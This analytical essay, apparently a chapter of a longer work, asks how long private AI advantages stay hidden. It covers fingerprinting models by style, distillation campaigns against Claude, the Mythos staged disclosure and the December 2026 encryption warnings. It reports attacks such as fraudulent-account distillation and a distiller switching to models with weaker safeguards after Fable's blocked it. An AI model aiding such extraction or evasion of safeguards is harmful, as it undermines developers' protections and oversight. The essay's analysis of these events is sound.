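Models write differently, and the differences can survive a good deal of editing. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on answers from eight models, each from a different family. It identified the right model 81 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. After another model had reworded the answers and the researchers had removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, the classifier was still right 56 per cent of the time. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. For pairs of Meta's Llama models, accuracy was between 61 and 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

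Much of this evidence is in word choice. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites a classifier that counted only words and pairs of words and told five chat systems apart 85.5 per cent of the time. Observers who can question a model directly do better. The same paper cites LLMmap, which used eight designed exchanges to identify 42 model versions with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

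All these methods choose from a list of known models. A private model isn't on the list, so they would attribute its work to whichever known model writes most like it. That error would help the owner, because observers would credit the work to a product they could buy. But if the private model was the successor to a public one, the resemblance could lead observers to its developer.

In August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many companies' models. Its provider was anonymous and kept every prompt, as Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers*. Within a day or so, Ben Davis, an independent researcher, said he was 99 per cent sure that the model belonged to the GLM series made by the Chinese company Zhipu.

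李's Chinese news report *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude* sets out evidence linking the AI model Ox Alpha to Zhipu's GLM models. Models break their input into small units called tokens, and the service shows users the token count. On 25 prompts, Ox Alpha's counts differed from those of GLM-5.3 by exactly 75 every time, which suggested a shared vocabulary plus a hidden instruction of fixed length. Its counts for four test videos were identical to those of another GLM model, and it used about as many emoji. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Zhipu confirmed on 27 August that the model was its GLM-5.3-Flash.

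Davis's best evidence came from using the service, and a reader who saw only a finished report would have had little besides the emoji. Style alone can suggest more than one model. When another anonymous model, Union Alpha, appeared in September, some users thought it wrote like GPT and others took it for a GLM, according to AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*.

The false name did not hide Ox Alpha's strength either, because anyone could test it. In Davis's trial, it completed eight of ten programming tasks, a higher rate than he had recorded for several leading models, but ten tasks are too few to rank the models reliably.

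Zhipu was hardly trying to keep a secret. 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026) lists earlier anonymous tests by Xiaomi, Ant and Alibaba and describes anonymity as a form of marketing. A developer that wants people to guess can leave clues that a more secretive one would remove, so Davis's quick success is weak evidence about whether a serious attempt to hide would work.

### When people take the credit

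If a person's name is on the work, readers may never think to check whether a model produced it. Style is weak evidence of a model's involvement. Researchers have had some success in attributing source code to particular models, but programmers commonly use AI assistants, so finding signs of AI in a program no longer reveals much. In mathematics, a proof can be correct and contain no telltale words. The main clues are how much one person produces and how wide a range of subjects it covers.

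Suppose a mathematician proves three notable theorems a year on average. If they arrive at random, she would prove ten or more in a year only about once in 900 years. Ten mathematicians could each publish one extra theorem without anyone noticing, but then ten people would know the secret, and each would have to answer questions about a proof she hadn't found. Results in many fields are harder to explain than a fast pace in one. Someone who solved a famous problem in number theory in March and another in fluid dynamics in April would attract attention even if she published nothing else that year.

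A developer could also release its results slowly. A more secretive company than OpenAI could have spread Astra's ten mathematical solutions over five years and published them under its researchers' names. It would have risked losing credit for some of them, because competitors' models might have found them first.

Observers also have to compare a person's output with what people can achieve using public AI, and that grows every year. A programmer who rewrites a large system in a week may just be using a good public model. To show that something stronger was involved, a sceptic would have to give the best public models the same task and see them fail repeatedly. That is possible for a theorem or a program, but much harder for a business decision, which nobody can rerun.

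Strategic advice leaves outsiders the least to examine. An executive can read a private model's recommendation and repeat it at a meeting in her own words. Suppose half of the major decisions at similar companies turn out well, and the model raises her share to 60 per cent. Each outcome then carries

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02 nats,

the same as each item in the earlier example. At ten major decisions a year, outsiders would need about 34 years to multiply the odds by 1,000. The tunnel firm, which wins nine bids in ten where an ordinary firm wins five, would reach the same point after about 19 bids.

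Real observers would need even longer, because they rarely agree on whether a decision turned out well and because a gifted executive would produce the same record without AI. Her colleagues are more likely to guess, since they may notice that she never commits to a decision before going back to her office.

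## What does a widely sold model teach its competitors?

The tunnel firm sells tunnels and keeps its model in-house. If it also sold estimates at $500 each, a competitor could order a few for tunnels it had already dug and find out how accurate they were. It could then spend $5 million on estimates for 10,000 imaginary tunnels and train its own model on them.

Companies that sell general AI models reveal information to competitors in two ways. Competitors can see from the models that a result is possible and worth pursuing, and they can train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation.

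A demonstration can change what competitors do even if it reveals nothing about the method. Suppose a laboratory thinks an untried training method has a 10 per cent chance of working. Trying it would cost $50 million, and success would bring in $300 million, so on average the laboratory would lose $20 million. Then another company releases a product that clearly uses something similar. If the laboratory now puts the chance at 60 per cent, it would gain $130 million on average.

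### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends a large set of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains a second model, the student, to produce similar text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that this is a normal technique that leading developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that covertly use it on a competitor's model.

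In distillation, the student model never receives the teacher model's code or weights (the numbers that training produces). LawAI therefore argues that "theft" is an inaccurate word for distillation, and that copyright does not protect what the distiller takes.

The most valuable thing to copy is usually the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before it answers. A student model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right 80 per cent of the time will reach the correct answer only about once in 87 attempts, so it will learn slowly from final answers alone. A trace gives it a good example of every step. If training on traces raised its success rate on each step to 95 per cent, it would solve the problem 36 per cent of the time.

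Developers therefore often hide the trace or replace it with a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports Anthropic's test of how much this helps. A student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. A student trained on summarised traces still solved 359 problems (71.8 per cent), 43 fewer than the first. Both students learned from Claude, so the test measures the value of hiding the full reasoning, not the total gain from distillation.

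### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 12 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It also published charts showing accuracy rising with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. But it kept the details of the method secret and showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

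The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days later, and the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same exam, about as high as the latest version of o1. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described how it had trained the model.

DeepSeek published an important part of that method, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, in February 2024, before o1 appeared. It also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with no examples of reasoning to imitate during the reinforcement learning stage. Rewards for correct answers and for following a set format raised its exam score from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Other groups soon obtained similar gains by applying the method to other models. OpenAI's charts may have encouraged DeepSeek to invest more in this approach, but they did not show how to carry it out.

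The allegations of copying mostly concern training data. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately use OpenAI's outputs to train V3, the general model from which it built R1. It has also said that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Those answers could have made V3 easier to turn into a reasoning model, even if DeepSeek did not collect them for that purpose.

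In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI went further with a joint advisory listing models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3. Most of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1, so they can't explain its original success. They could have contributed to later versions, which DeepSeek released under the same names. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time, but not o1.

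The agencies have a better point about cost. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for V3 covered only the final training run. It left out earlier research and, if the agencies are right, the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation. Anyone who used that figure to estimate a competitor's cost of catching up would have underestimated the leaders' advantage.

### The accusations of 2026

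In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

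In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had generated nearly 29 million more exchanges through 25,000 accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and given much larger figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
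|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover such different lengths of time that they are a poor guide to who was copying fastest. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

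The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic said that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this trade as harder to stop than direct campaigns. A developer can ban a customer who asks suspicious questions, but it can't easily stop an ordinary customer's records from being sold.

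In their 8 September advisory, the agencies named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.ai), and said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot. It linked part of a large campaign to people associated with the company but offered no hard evidence for the link, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

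China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) adds that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

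After the June accusation, Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". He pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, and the company competes with those it accuses. It also supports limits on chip exports to China and has argued that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are. However, it has offered evidence besides the counts, saying in February that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched the timing of MiniMax's campaign to that company's public product plans.

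The copying also exposed the copiers' customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and had saved the answers for training. Two of these customers thought they were using a Chinese model. One, who Anthropic believed was connected to the Chinese army, had uploaded surveillance records of a single person. The other had sent a request containing working passwords for a Russian government database.

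### How much does copying explain?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". But the number of exchanges does not measure what a student model learned from them. During one ten-day period, for example, most of Zhipu's exchanges were requests to clean up text it had already collected.

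A small amount of one model's output can greatly improve another model. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. Before this training, the Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems on the mathematics exam that OpenAI had used to test o1. Afterward it solved 15, and 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. So even the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February could matter a great deal.

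DeepSeek's own research on R1 contains a more direct comparison, in which a small model did much better when trained on R1's outputs than when it learned by trial and error through reinforcement learning. The model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, solved 47 per cent of the exam after reinforcement learning and 72.6 per cent after training on R1's outputs instead, not far below R1 itself.

Distillation works less well when the student lacks the underlying ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, studied open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. The models impressed human raters because they had learned ChatGPT's confident style. In closer tests, however, they improved little on tasks that the training data did not cover well, and using a stronger base model helped more than adding examples. In its own recent research, Anthropic reports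 broader gains from training on reasoning traces, including in subjects that the copied exchanges barely mentioned. Anthropic's result is more relevant to today's campaigns, but a company still needs the chips and skill to build a capable student.

None of these experiments measures how much Alibaba or Moonshot gained. To find out, researchers would have to train one of these companies' large models twice, once with the copied data and once without it, and nobody has published such a test. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the central question in the dispute.

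Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models provide some indirect evidence. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158, a 5-point lead.

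Most of the narrowing therefore happened before or around late 2024, the agencies' start date for the campaigns they describe. The gap widened during 2025, when they say several campaigns were under way. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that copying accounts for most of China's progress. Copying may still have helped, since the gap might have widened further without it, and earlier copying may have gone unnoticed.

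The case of Kimi K3 is also less clear than the advisory suggests. The agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and people were already arguing about K3 by 23 July. Six weeks is enough to add data in the last stages of training, but not to build a leading model from scratch. Anthropic's September findings mention only one distillation case involving a Fable model, an attempt by Zhipu. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) noted the lack of evidence for copying, and some pointed to technical innovations in the model.

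The index also gives a rough estimate of the lag in months. The American frontier rose from about 142 points in January 2025 to 163 in June 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, a 5-point lead equals about four months, or less if progress has sped up. Epoch AI earlier estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so the lag between closed and open models is probably similar.

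The lag can be shorter on particular skills. Ornith (2026), which develops open models, reported in August that its largest model scored 86.1 on the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8, which had been available since at least June. On another programming test, DeepSWE, Ornith's model scored 56 and Opus 4.8 scored 59.

Competitors can also catch up with a model they have never been able to use. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April and has seen no attempts to distil it. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by the end of September Anthropic was warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled hacking skills from other American models, so restricting Mythos did not cut off every source of help. By announcing Mythos, Anthropic had also shown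 every competitor what to aim for.

All these estimates leave out the leading developers' unreleased models, so the real lead is longer, by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

### What developers give up by hiding more

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new measures have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. A cut of that size would leave about 1.5 million to 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train its small reasoning models, so even 1.5 million exchanges could be useful to a competitor. The remaining data may be less valuable, however, if it contains summaries instead of full reasoning.

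The measures have cost Anthropic what it calls meaningful revenue, because distillers are paying customers. It reportedly turned away traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. A company that needs money to train its next model has a reason to tolerate some copying, especially if it expects blocked distillers to go to a competitor.

The protection also causes problems for honest customers. Anthropic's filters wrongly block fewer than one harmless request in 1,000, but a business that sends a million requests a day could still have hundreds blocked. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests. It has also stopped many customers from editing the conversation that comes before a piece of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic admits that such editing has legitimate uses, and some developers have had to change their software.

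Hiding the reasoning makes a model harder to check. A programmer who sees only a summary may not notice that the model misunderstood the task halfway through, and outside researchers lose evidence about why it behaves as it does. DeepSeek let users read R1's full reasoning, and many of them liked this. A few weeks later OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries for its o3-mini model, though it still withheld the full text to make distillation harder.

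The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This could spoil a competitor's training data without alerting the competitor. But if a developer suspected the wrong customer, someone who had paid for good answers would get worse ones and have no way of knowing.

One developer's restrictions can also send distillers to another developer's models. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Zhipu's employees chose those two because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

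## Can an advantage be shared with a few partners and stay contained?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave companies that write widely used software access to Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from nearly everyone else, so that those companies could repair their products before attackers had anything as capable. This is a kind of staged disclosure, in which the holder of a capability first tells the people who can fix what it threatens, and tells the public later. How long the secret lasts depends largely on how many people must act to complete the repair.

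### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The public heard of Mythos before Anthropic intended. On 26 March, Fortune reported that the company had left a draft announcement among files that anyone could open online. The draft included a warning about the model's hacking ability. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model.

The official announcement followed on 7 April. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Mythos to companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it for defence. Anthropic said that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

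Most of those flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic could not describe them. For many it published only a hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the finding in April. This method lets a developer prove later that it knew something without revealing it now.

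Containment failed in a small way almost at once. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online group had been using Mythos through a contractor's systems since the day of the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond that contractor. Such a leak is likely even when every partner is careful, because small risks add up across dozens of organisations, as they do across insiders who might talk.

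Outside reviewers found that Mythos was a real advance, though they did not share all of the excitement about it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done, but the simulated network had no defenders watching it. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but found it unclear how much better the model was at discovering them in practice.

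AISLE, a security company, gave small, freely available models the pieces of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had made public, and several spotted them. This task is much easier than searching a whole program, because AISLE had already chosen where to look. AISLE also sells a competing service. Still, the test suggests that outsiders who know roughly where a flaw is don't need a model like Mythos to find it.

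The partners' repairs can provide that kind of clue. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced in April that a single new version fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. An attacker can compare two versions of a program to work out what was repaired, then attack people who haven't updated. Mozilla could limit this danger because most copies of Firefox update themselves, without users needing to know what was wrong.

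Anthropic's lead over its competitors was short. The AI Security Institute soon found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on sale in late April, could also complete the simulated attack. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The partners therefore had a head start of about two months, which is long enough to fix a browser, but replacing the software in a power station takes longer.

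### A week of warnings about encryption

Later that year, AI companies found weaknesses that no single software maker could repair. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the US government since the summer. They told officials that their models were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption, and this stayed secret for months. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

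The first public news that week, on Monday 30 November, was about something else. Anthropic published a theoretical attack, devised by unreleased Claude models, on two post-quantum standards, which are newer forms of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. It had already shown the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the cryptographers found the attack needed far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

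On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The agencies named no companies or algorithms, so even specialists could not tell whether the warning referred to Monday's research.

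That evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the NSA in a 54-word statement. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had received a briefing on the findings and wrote about them on X. Torpey (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* that Prince told readers to assume the discoveries affected any system using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography. In a post he later deleted, Prince also suggested that the findings were worse than a break of RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA.

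Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to authorise payments. Its price fell 14 per cent, from about $59,300 shortly after Prince's posts to about $50,900 on Thursday morning. Grigera Naón (2026) reported that day, in *Bitcoin tumbles to $51,000 after Anthropic and tech giants back NSA call*, that it had recovered to around $54,000. By early Saturday it was below $41,000. Cryptocurrencies together lost about $200 billion in 24 hours, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

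Rumour caused part of the fall in Bitcoin's price. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, argues that prominent people filled in the missing details with alarming guesses. But investors also had a rational reason to sell, because nobody can order Bitcoin's users to replace an algorithm the way a bank can order its staff to. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reports that Standard Chartered halved its forecast for the 2027 price because the network's decentralised governance could slow the upgrade.

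On Thursday, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Monday's research. The agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, and when journalists asked who had made it, the agency referred them to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The Financial Times named OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. The companies confirmed this on Saturday 5 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

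In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". Both are moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned.

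| | What the public knew by 5 December | What remained secret |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | AI had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | How many weaknesses, and how serious each one is |
| Source | OpenAI and Anthropic, using unreleased models | Which models |
| Urgency | No immediate threat, but organisations should move faster | How much computing power an attack would need |
| Algorithms | The new post-quantum standards are unaffected | Which algorithms are weak |
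| Method | The weaknesses lie in the mathematics | How the models found them, or how to exploit them |
| Timing | "In recent months" | The exact dates |

As far as anyone outside can tell, the companies and agencies kept the method secret. But the companies' names came out within a day of the warning, and a partner who needed to know was one of the first people to reveal too much.

### Why defenders had to speak

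No single company can patch a mathematical weakness in an algorithm the way Mozilla can patch a flaw in Firefox, because the same algorithm runs in browsers, payment terminals, satellites and door locks from thousands of makers. Each maker has to replace the algorithm, and somebody has to give them a reason to spend the money.

Governments already had one reason to move their systems. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) describes a June order that told federal agencies to move their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, with the stated purpose of protecting them from quantum computers. The NSA could have kept citing quantum computers alone, an excellent cover story because the threat is real. But Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's technology chief, said that some people might see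 such deadlines as more optional than governments intended, and that it was no defence to argue that a powerful enough quantum computer might never arrive. News of an actual discovery made that argument harder to use, but it also revealed that there had been a discovery.

Waiting was also costly because adversaries can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. If messages must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and a working attack is z years away, then some secrets will come out too early whenever

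x + y > z.

If a hospital must keep its records private for ten years and needs four years to change its systems, it is already too late if an attack will work in 13 years. The hospital would also never see evidence of this use of a private AI advantage, because a spy who decrypts a recording does so on his own machines, as the codebreakers at Bletchley Park did, and leaves no trace on the target's.

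Even careful warnings help an attacker somewhat, because each reassurance rules something out. By Saturday an outsider knew that the weaknesses concerned algorithms in use, that the post-quantum standards did not share them, and that they had nothing to do with Monday's papers. Press reports added that nobody had broken RSA-2048. Suppose a rival laboratory has eight equally likely places to look and needs a month to search each. It would find the right one in 4.5 months on average. If official denials rule out four, the average falls to 2.5 months.

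The NSA's technical guidance may contain another clue, though a weak one. The agency told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely, and suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't change yet. But the government had never approved the methods on the removal list for national security systems, so removing them could be routine.

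### A secret inside the Data Encryption Standard

In the 1970s, IBM and the NSA defended the public against a secret method of attack without revealing it. Early in the decade, the US government asked for a cipher that banks and other businesses could use, and IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each of which passes the data through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes.

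By 1974 IBM's designers had discovered the attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for differences between the results that appear more often than they would by chance. These patterns reveal parts of the key. They start in the cipher's lookup tables, called S-boxes, so IBM chose tables that weakened the patterns. For any difference between two inputs to an S-box, at most 8 of the 32 pairs with that difference could produce the same difference between the outputs.

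The NSA already knew about the attack. After talking to the agency, IBM agreed to keep both the attack and the reasons for its tables secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing the reasons would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and so would have reduced an American advantage.

The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir independently discovered the attack and published it in 1990. They were surprised by how well DES resisted it. Their best pattern passed through two rounds of the cipher in about one of every 234 pairs of inputs, and breaking the full cipher required this to happen six times in a row, which occurs about once in 234⁶, or 160 trillion, pairs. If DES had used weaker tables that let the pattern through once in 50 pairs, it would have occurred once in 50⁶, or about 16 billion, pairs, roughly 10,000 times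 fewer.

It helped IBM greatly that only the designers needed to act. Banks that bought DES got the protection with it, just as Firefox users got Mozilla's fixes, and nobody had to explain why the tables contained those particular numbers. But the published tables did reveal that there was a secret. Outside experts noticed that the numbers weren't random, and some wrongly suspected that the NSA had hidden a back door in them.

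They had some grounds for distrust. The NSA had also persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another. The secrecy also put users of other ciphers at risk. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, apparently without knowing about differential cryptanalysis, and Biham and Shamir could break its eight-round version with a few thousand chosen messages.

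### Does a second discovery mean that a third is near?

Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses without the other's help, which suggests that such discoveries are not very hard for a developer with the strongest models. If each company had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in that period, both would succeed 1 time in 400, compared with 1 time in 4 if each had a 50 per cent chance. The two successes together therefore favour a 50 per cent chance over a 5 per cent chance by 100 to 1.

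This argument is weaker than it looks because the two companies train similar models, hire from the same small group of people and test for the same dangers, so their successes are not independent. They also haven't said that they found the same weaknesses. And two discoveries don't always mean that others will soon follow. In the case of DES, the NSA and IBM both knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, but academics took another 16 years to find it.

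Few academics worked on ciphers in 1974, however, and today's leading developers have close followers. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months, according to the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier. If the American companies made their discoveries in August 2026, a follower seven months behind would match them in March 2027. That is before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish protecting their own systems, and more than three years before the British and American deadlines at the end of the decade. The March 2027 date is a rough estimate because the lag comes from general benchmarks, not tests of codebreaking, and because the dates of the companies' discoveries are secret. Even so, defenders can't safely assume that others will again take 16 years to catch up.

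Theft could end the exclusivity sooner. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that the government asked the companies to pause it. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted to confine any further research to a small team working closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

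### Who should know first?

The case for staged disclosure is that attacks are faster than repairs. Publishing a full method on the day of its discovery would let any competent attacker use it immediately, while hospitals and power companies would need years to respond. Saying nothing would leave them exposed to the next group that found it. Telling the people who can make repairs first, then warning everyone else without revealing the method, gives defenders at least part of the time they need.

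Anthropic and OpenAI also argued that the research should be done because a developer that stopped looking for weaknesses in ciphers would leave them for others to find. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried and failed to break it. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. She is probably right if developers are only months apart, although a pause could still delay adversaries who would have to steal the discoveries.

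The objection to sharing in stages is that it leaves very valuable knowledge with a few companies and one government for as long as they choose. Anthropic decided which organisations got early access to Mythos. Most of the best-known ones were large American companies, and their smaller competitors had to wait. In December the US government decided when its British ally would hear about the weaknesses, and most countries learned of them from the news. The NSA's job includes breaking foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has a reason to want other governments to be slow to respond. In the 1970s it helped keep differential cryptanalysis secret, partly to preserve that kind of advantage.

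VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, sometimes slows them down, and acts "like a secret regulatory regime". He thought the handling of the encryption findings looked smart and proactive. It may well have been, but outsiders can't check, and the same secrecy would hide a bad decision.

Secrecy also makes warnings harder to believe. In October, early warnings about flaws in the programming language PHP exaggerated how easily hackers could exploit them. Sabin worries that after several such scares, people will ignore an accurate warning.

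The handling of Anthropic's post-quantum research suggests a partial remedy. Outside cryptographers saw that work before publication and could tell the public, with some authority, that the attack was impractical. No independent group has done the same for the weaknesses announced on 2 December. A small panel from several countries could examine them in confidence and publish only a judgement of how serious they are. A few more people could then leak the details, but the public would have a better source of information than Prince's posts.

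A deadline would limit how long the privileged group keeps its advantage. Researchers who find software flaws commonly give the maker about 90 days and then publish, whether or not a fix is ready. Ninety days is far too short to replace the world's encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have not given a date for publishing their methods, so the companies and the NSA will have to decide for themselves when the rest of the world is safe enough for the methods to be published.

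## When does influence depend on showing the advantage?

The agencies and companies that warned about encryption in December could not persuade anyone to act without revealing that a discovery existed. Other kinds of influence also depend on people believing that the advantage exists. If the tunnel firm wants to use its model to justify borrowing $200 million, the bank has to believe that the model works. The firm also can't use the model to scare a competitor away from a contract while everyone thinks its estimates are ordinary.

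Armed forces have faced this problem for much longer. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study of when states should reveal new weapons, quotes President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, as saying "There's no deterrence in a black program," meaning a secret one. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimetr, its version of the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, secret for some time.

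### What makes a secret safe to reveal?

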